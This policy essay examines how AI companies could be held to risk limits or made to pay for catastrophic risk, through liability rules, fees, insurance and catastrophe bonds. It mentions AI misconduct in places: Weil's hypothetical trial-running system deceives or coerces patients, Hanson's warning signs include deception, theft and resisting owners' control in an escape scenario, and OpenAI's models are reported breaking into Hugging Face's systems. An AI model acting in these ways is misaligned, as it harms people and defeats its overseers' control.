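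Limits on single reactors also cover little of the risk from failures with a common cause. In 2011 one earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima. Adding one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl gives five meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That is 2.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, which is above the American benchmark.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that AI companies define how much risk is acceptable, in terms of likelihood and severity. They thought risk estimates were too unreliable to use directly in deciding whether a company may go ahead, so they recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set *capability thresholds*, which specify what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards.

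Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The novelist Pearl Buck later interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton and reported that he would not have gone ahead if the chance were above about three in a million. The physicist Max Tegmark cites this as a precedent for AI. He and his colleagues want AI companies to calculate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI, which they call the Compton constant.

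Ordinary industrial standards would be much stricter. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers it intolerable for a single industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. If that limit fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, it would be about 1 in 83 billion a year for an accident that killed a tenth of humanity.

The median expert on the 2026 forecasting panel put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08%, even with slow progress. That is about 270 times Compton's limit. Spread over five years, it is 13 million times the limit extrapolated from the British standard. On this estimate, either limit would stop frontier development. A company that disputed the estimate could not use its safety record to prove that its risk was below either limit.

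This difficulty may explain why companies prefer limits on capability. According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a limit. The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. As with reactors, a limit on each model would let the total risk grow as more companies reached it.

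Amodei also recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve its successors, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It is therefore willing to accept some delay alone, though less than it would like the law to impose on everyone.

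### Dividing one limit among several companies

A regulator that wants to control the total risk has to limit it and divide that limit among companies. The table compares a fixed limit for each company with a fixed limit for the industry. The figures are invented and show chances per 10 million per year.

| Number of companies | Total if each may have a risk of 2 | Limit for each if the total may be 10 |
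|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 |

The regulator can keep the total within the limit without knowing how the companies' failures are related, because the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If all five would fail together, the true total is only 2, so the limit would be five times as strict as necessary. But the sum leaves out harm that arises only when two companies' products work together, such as an attack that needs both, so the regulator would have to set aside part of the total for such cases.

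New entrants create a harder problem. With equal shares, a sixth company would reduce each existing company's limit from 2 to 1.67. A company that had been complying could then break the rule without changing anything it does, so all five would have a reason to oppose newcomers. They might also split into subsidiaries to claim more shares, unless the regulator counted companies under common ownership as one.

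The regulator could instead keep part of the total in reserve. The European Union did this in its carbon market from 2013 to 2020, setting aside 5% of emission allowances for new entrants. If an AI regulator reserved 2 of the 10 units, the five existing companies would get 1.6 each. A sixth company could also get 1.6, but only 0.4 would be left for a seventh.

Companies may also be unable to reduce their risk below some minimum. If that minimum were 5, a total limit of 10 would leave room for only two companies. The regulator could give both places to existing companies, but this would protect them from safer newcomers. Choosing the safest applicants instead would reward precautions, but the regulator would need reliable estimates of each applicant's risk, and two companies would hold concentrated power over the technology.

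Developers outside the regulator's control make a worldwide limit even harder to apply. If one foreign company had a risk of 10, it would use up the whole allowance, and every domestic company would have to close even though the foreign risk remained. A legislature could instead limit only the total from companies it can regulate, but the worldwide total could still rise with every new developer abroad.

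## How could each AI company be made to pay for the risk it creates?

A limit on risk does not make a company pay for the risk it creates within the limit. A legislature could make the company pay through the courts after it causes harm, or beforehand through a fee or compulsory insurance. Courts have long experience with making companies pay after harm occurs, and have developed several ways to divide damages among them.

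### Paying after the harm

Under *joint and several liability*, victims can collect all their damages from any one of the responsible parties. Suppose three AI companies together cause $900 million of damage, and one is bankrupt. The victims can collect the full $900 million from either of the other two, and the company that pays can then ask the other to contribute. Victims normally have to show that each company they sue helped cause the harm.

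Courts have sometimes relaxed that requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's highest court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the shot was not his.

The same court, the Supreme Court of California, faced a harder case in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell was exposed to DES before birth and later developed a tumour, but she could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took. About 200 companies had made the drug, and only five were parties to the appeal. The court declined to hold those five liable for everything, because possibly none of them had made the pills.

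The court adopted *market-share liability* instead. Under *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*, each producer pays in proportion to its share of the market. A company with 10% of the market would pay $100,000 of a $1 million award. A company can avoid liability by proving that it did not make the product, and one of the original defendants did so by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. *California Expands Tort Liability Under the Novel "Market Share" Theory*, a law review note, says the decision removed the victim's burden of identifying the negligent party.

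Market shares were a reasonable measure because every company made its pills to the same formula. Over thousands of lawsuits, each would pay for roughly the amount of harm its own pills had done. AI models, however, can differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose company A has 80% of the market and company B has 20%, but each use of B's model is eight times as likely to help an attacker. B then causes two-thirds of the harm but pays for only a fifth of it. A court could correct for this only if it knew how dangerous each model was.

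### Nuclear power

Nuclear law simplifies the question by *channelling* liability to the operator of the power plant. In the United States, this works mainly through insurance. A victim may sue a company that supplied a faulty part, but the operator's insurance pays the claim. After a serious release of radiation, operators also give up the defence that they were not negligent.

The American nuclear insurance system dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and has two layers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess through a second premium of up to about $158 million per reactor. The statute,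 as reproduced by OpenJurist, lets owners defer all or most of this second premium until an accident requires it.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) adds up the two layers:

95 × $158 million + $500 million = $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge on the deferred premiums can bring the total to just over $16 billion. If that is not enough, the industry owes nothing more, but Congress must consider further relief.

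In an accident that cost $5.25 billion, the insurers of the damaged plant would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would pay the other $4.75 billion through the second layer, at $50 million per reactor. Owners therefore have a financial reason to worry about one another's safety, but a careless owner would pay no more per reactor than a careful one. No accident has severely tested this arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the insurance pools paid about $71 million, roughly half of the cover then available from the first layer.

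The table compares what victims have to prove under the three rules.

| Rule | Proof of who caused the harm | How the companies share the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Needed for each company, unless a court shifts the burden of proof | Any one may have to pay everything and then seek contributions |
| Market-share liability | Only the type of product, not its maker | In proportion to sales |
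| Price-Anderson | Which plant had the accident, but not who was at fault there | The plant's insurers pay first, then all reactor owners contribute equally |

Reactor locations are known, so it is easy to identify the plant responsible for a nuclear accident. An AI model may run in thousands of businesses at once, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) points out, and one defect could cause losses in all of them. Channelling liability to the developer would remove arguments about which business had used the model carelessly, but someone would still have to trace the harm to that model.

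### Why payment after the event is not enough

The whole nuclear pool would cover about 1.6% of a disaster that cost $1 trillion. A frontier AI company may be richer than a nuclear operator, but even one worth $2 trillion could pay compensation for only 200,000 deaths at $10 million each. After human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters for which compensation would not be feasible.

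Tan is more optimistic about deterrence. In his model of two rivals racing to deploy a powerful AI, a private liability equal to twice the damage each rival would suffer is enough to remove the incentive to deploy too early. In the earlier example, going first was worth 8, the chance of disaster was 10% and each rival would lose 100. A liability of 200 would add 20 to the expected cost of going first, so the company would do better to wait.

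Tan accepts that nobody could enforce the liability after an existential disaster. He argues that it would still deter companies, because they cannot tell before deploying an AI whether a failure would be survivable. If courts could still collect after half of all failures, the expected liability would be 10, which is still more than the 8 gained by going first. But this assumes the company could pay 200. If it had assets of only 50, its expected liability would be 2.5, and going first would again be worthwhile.

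### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when they cause a smaller harm that reveals the same danger. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some people into joining, and they fall ill and sue. The system would evidently harm people to reach its goal, and its makers could not have been sure that the damage would be so limited.

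Courts already award *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensating the victim, for especially bad conduct. Weil would use them to make the company pay for the risk it took. A victim's share, *S*, would be

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. *C_P* is this victim's ordinary compensation, and *C_T* is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. *E_P* measures how much precautions against the victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halved the victim's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E_P* is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, *E_P* is 0.2. *E_A* is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

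The system deceived some patients and overcharged others by mistake. Suppose it created a 1 in a million chance of extinction. Counting only American deaths, at $10 million each, *N* is $3.4 billion.

| Group | Compensation | Relation to the larger danger | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived patients | $50 million | 0.8 | $2.72 billion |
| Overcharged patients | $50 million | 0.2 | $0.68 billion |
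| **Total** | **$100 million** | **0.5 (average)** | **$3.4 billion** |

A deceived patient with $1 million of injuries would receive another $54.4 million. If the company had prevented the billing mistakes without making the system less deceptive, it would have saved $50 million in compensation, but its punitive damages would still have been $3.4 billion, because only reducing the risk of catastrophe would have lowered them.

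The example assumes that the smaller harms were certain to happen. If they had only a 10% chance, the expected compensable harm was $10 million, and the formula gives punitive damages of $34 billion when they do happen. The company's expected payment is still $3.4 billion, because it pays ten times as much one time in ten. Weil also suggests that courts could estimate *C_T* from the harm the system actually did. That would be easier, but in this case the company's expected payment would be only $340 million, a tenth of the risk it had created.

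A jury would set *N* with the help of expert witnesses. Weil suggests that independent testers list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate how likely the system is to be capable of each one and, if it is capable, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe that way. The total would be a minimum, because the testers might miss some possibilities. The jury could consider only what the company knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the system.

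Each company would pay for the risk of its own conduct, so the court would not have to divide an industry-wide total. But Weil's formula does not specify whether *N* should be smaller if a rival would have released an equally dangerous system anyway. A court that reduced *N* for this reason would be measuring marginal risk instead of absolute risk.

In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also acknowledges that companies might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. A developer could, for example, train its system to treat patients well without making it less willing to deceive people elsewhere. Weil therefore wants the formula to give heavy weight to how closely a harm is related to the catastrophic risk.

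Punitive damages are one part of a larger plan that also includes strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a February talk by Weil. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability because the law treats them as abnormally dangerous.

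Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect less from the courts. They see lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability has the advantage of addressing the central problem directly.

### A fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, gives four objections to Weil's proposal. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that are related to the largest risks may be hard to find. Courts' estimates would vary widely and ignore much of the available information. And companies would get such an unclear signal about what to improve that they might consider good lawyers a less risky investment than improving safety.

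He instead proposes a compulsory government programme in which developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. Officials would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and respondents to a yearly survey would estimate how likely those disasters were. For example, if respondents thought a run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, and officials valued each life at $10 million, the fee would be $100 million.

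Officials could not reward respondents for being right about a catastrophe that may never happen. Trout would instead use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted:

information score = log(share who gave the answer ÷ share predicted to give it)

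Suppose the question is whether a certain type of model has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Respondents predict on average that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. A "yes" then scores log(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.41, and a "no" scores log(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −0.13.

Paying more for answers that are more common than predicted rewards honesty because people's opinions influence their guesses about everyone else. An expert who thinks the risk is high will usually expect more colleagues to agree with her than a sceptic would. She knows sceptics' lower guesses about how many agree will bring down the average prediction, so she expects her honest answer to be more common than predicted. She therefore expects to earn the most by giving it, provided she believes most other respondents are honest.

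The method can discourage lying, but it can't correct a mistake that the honest experts share. If nearly all of them overlook the same danger, the fee will be too low, and the few who noticed it may not earn more than the rest.

Trout would include the developers in the survey because they know the most about their own models, though they also have the strongest reason to understate the risk. He suggests paying so much for good answers that lying would not be worthwhile, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Under the second option, each developer could still try to raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating the danger, so independent experts would make up the great majority of respondents. The government would heavily fine collusion, reward people who reported it, and prohibit participants from polling the experts just before the official survey.

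Trout recommends basing the fee on *effective compute*, the amount of computing power adjusted for improvements in methods. If the survey covered only computing power, two companies that used the same amount would pay the same fee even if one had much better safeguards. Trout criticizes nuclear indemnity fees for a similar fault, because they depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. For the fees to reflect differences in safeguards, the survey would need to cover each company's safeguards too.

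He would spend some of the money on safety research through *quadratic financing*, in which the government adds more to projects with many contributors. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four companies gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one company gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The extra money would go to research that several companies found useful but that each might otherwise leave the others to fund.

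### Paying people in advance

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested in 2023 that AI companies should owe the public "apocalypse insurance". He reasoned that anyone who risks other people's lives and property without being able to pay for the loss is taking something from them. Because nobody could collect after an apocalypse, the company would have to pay people beforehand. If each life is valued at $10 million, a company that creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would owe each person $1,000, or $8.3 trillion in total.

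Soares was illustrating a principle rather than proposing a detailed policy, and did not specify who would set the probability or how to separate one company's risk from another's. Readers of his essay objected that, instead of paying money, a company might offer the public a larger share of the wealth it expected to create, which would cost it nothing now and leave the danger unchanged. They added that people would ask for very different sums to accept the same risk, and that if everyone had to consent, a single refusal could stop the work.

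The economist Robin Hanson made a proposal the same year that requires no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He was concerned with "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly and escapes its owner's control. His liability rule would increase the damages for any harm that resembled the early stages of that scenario:

damages = (M + H) × F^N

The owner of an AI system that caused harm would owe (*H* + *M*) × *F*ᴺ. *H* is the harm to the victims. A legislature would choose *M*, an amount added to the harm in every case, and *F*, a multiplier greater than 1. *N* is the number of warning signs, from a list of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include deliberate deception, stealing property, large changes in the system's values and resisting its owners' control. If *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3 and four of the signs contribute to $10 million of harm, the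 owner would owe $11 million × 3⁴, or $891 million.

This makes it easy to decide which company pays, since each pays for harm done by its own system. A court would also find it easier to decide whether a system had stolen something than to estimate the probability of extinction. But the multiplier has no fixed relation to the risk. Two systems with four warning signs each would have the same multiplier, even if one had little ability to do more damage and the other could have shut down a country's electricity.

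### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers sell *catastrophe bonds* to investors to share the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. Investors would put money in a separate fund, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a specified disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money.

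The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund each year. Investors want more than that for an unfamiliar risk, so developers would pay an additional four to six times the expected loss, for a total of 10 to 14% of the fund each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund could hold about $350 million to $500 million.

Part of each developer's payment would depend on an independent index of its safety practices, and investors would judge the remaining risk when they decided what return to accept. If the safest company paid 10% a year on $100 million of cover and the least safe paid 14%, the annual difference would be $4 million, far too little to change the plans of a company with billions in revenue.

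The bonds' returns could also fail to reflect the most serious risk. Investors in a $500 million fund lose the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so they have no reason to ask for a higher return to cover the larger disaster. They would not ask for more to cover extinction either, since money would then be useless to them. AI Frontiers expects the safety index to reduce the risk of extinction too, but this would depend on what the index's assessors chose to measure.

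The event that triggers payment also affects how well the bonds distinguish one company's risk from another's. A court decision would identify the responsible developer but might take years. Payment could be faster if it depended on total industry losses, but then careful companies would share the cost of a careless one's failure.

| Proposal | Who sets the probability of catastrophe | What makes one company's charge differ |
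|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | Juries, with expert evidence | The estimated risk from its own system |
| Trout's fee | A survey of experts | Its computing power, and its safeguards if the survey covers them |
| Soares's advance payments | Not specified | The risk it puts on other people |
| Hanson's multiplier | Nobody | The harm its system did and the number of warning signs |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Its score on a safety index |

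### Could companies avoid or misuse the charges?

Every proposal except Hanson's needs a probability that nobody knows. If one expert told a jury that the risk from the clinical trial system was 1 in a million and another said 1 in 1,000, Weil's *N* would be $3.4 billion by the first estimate and $3.4 trillion by the second. A lawsuit has an advantage over a survey because a court can order the company to hand over its internal tests and messages, but only after something has gone wrong.

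Companies could also influence the assessors who estimate their risk. According to CSIS, Weil has warned that if AI developers choose and pay their own assessors, they may shop around for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The same could happen with the safety index for catastrophe bonds. CSIS replies that governments can license assessors and bar them from owning shares in the companies they assess. A regulator could go further by assigning each company an assessor and paying the assessors from a common fund.

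A developer might avoid a country's fee on training runs by training its models abroad. A charge on selling models to the country's residents would be harder to avoid, because the developer would have to give up those customers. But the sales charge would not apply to a foreign developer that kept its model for its own use or published it for anyone to download. Victims could still sue for harm done in their own country, but they would struggle to collect from a developer with no assets there.

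People may also treat a charge as permission. In one experiment, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded several Israeli day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. An AI company that had paid $100 million for a training run might feel entitled to the risk. But the fines were small, and a high enough charge could make the most dangerous work unprofitable. A legislature could also combine the charge with a limit that no company could pay to exceed. Trout expects his fee to produce information that would help regulators write better rules, and does not intend it to replace regulation entirely.

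### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can make a company less careful, but insurers can counteract this with inspections, higher premiums for riskier customers, and conditions on coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines which effect is stronger. Trout wrote it after joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI risks.

He concludes that insurance has the most potential where companies would otherwise be far too careless. They may be careless because they could not pay for the damage, are racing rivals, expect a government rescue, or have overconfident leaders. The potential is greatest for catastrophes that harm people other than customers, because a company that loses sales when its product injures buyers already has a reason to improve it.

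Whether insurers fulfil this potential depends on the kinds of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the market works. Insurers competing for customers may charge too little. For frontier AI, Trout therefore recommends a single specialized insurer, preferably a *mutual*, which its policyholders own. Each AI company would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to insist that they take good precautions.

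Trout does not expect such an insurer to emerge without a law. In his view, the law should require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It should also prohibit *pure captives*, insurers that a single company owns and uses to cover only itself, because the company would then be paying premiums to itself. He thinks a broad requirement to insure against many routine risks would work less well.

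Insurance can fail to reduce risk. As CSIS recounts, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and did little to make their customers more secure. By routinely reimbursing ransom payments, the insurers may even have helped to finance the criminals. Their experience supports Trout's preference for a specialized insurer, although a monopoly could overcharge, or its owners could agree to be lenient with one another.

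### The insurance market in 2026

Most of the insurance industry has been moving away from covering AI. More than 60 American insurance groups applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and CSIS reports that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so.

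Insurers struggle to price AI risks because they can't see how customers use AI, and because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Specialized firms offer cover with low limits. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover, from its own funds.

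Developers also use contracts to pass losses to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A business that paid $100,000 and lost $10 million because of a faulty answer could usually recover only 1% of its loss. Such terms don't bind victims who never agreed to them, but those victims may have little leverage. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for defences that would benefit the wider AI community. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

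The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI insurance are exaggerated. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialized market to grow, as it did for cyberattacks. That seems plausible for ordinary business losses. Their argument is less reassuring about catastrophes, which private insurers have often needed government support to cover.

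Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called for compulsory liability insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's. A July 2026 report by AIUC and co-authors from insurers, Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere outlined a version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. If five companies shared a $20 billion fund equally, each might owe $4 billion after a disaster, about 25 times the most a nuclear plant owner would owe per reactor. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare such a system, with government money available only after the industry's runs out.

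Some legislators have proposed strict liability. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate the same year, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones. The European Union abandoned its planned AI liability directive but extended its strict liability rules for defective products to software, including AI. Member states must apply the new rules from December 2026. Victims will generally still have to show that the product was defective and caused their injury.

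Other bills would make it harder to collect damages from developers. Ohio's House Bill 628 would presume that a developer is not liable for a type of harm if a licensed organization had verified its system against that risk. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had intentionally done wrong, misled the organization or concealed a danger. A developer that passed an honest but inadequate inspection could therefore avoid paying for harm from a danger the inspectors had missed. Connecticut has enacted a milder version, a pilot programme beginning in July 2027 in which verification will count as evidence in civil lawsuits. CSIS supports this approach in a report sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the approach.
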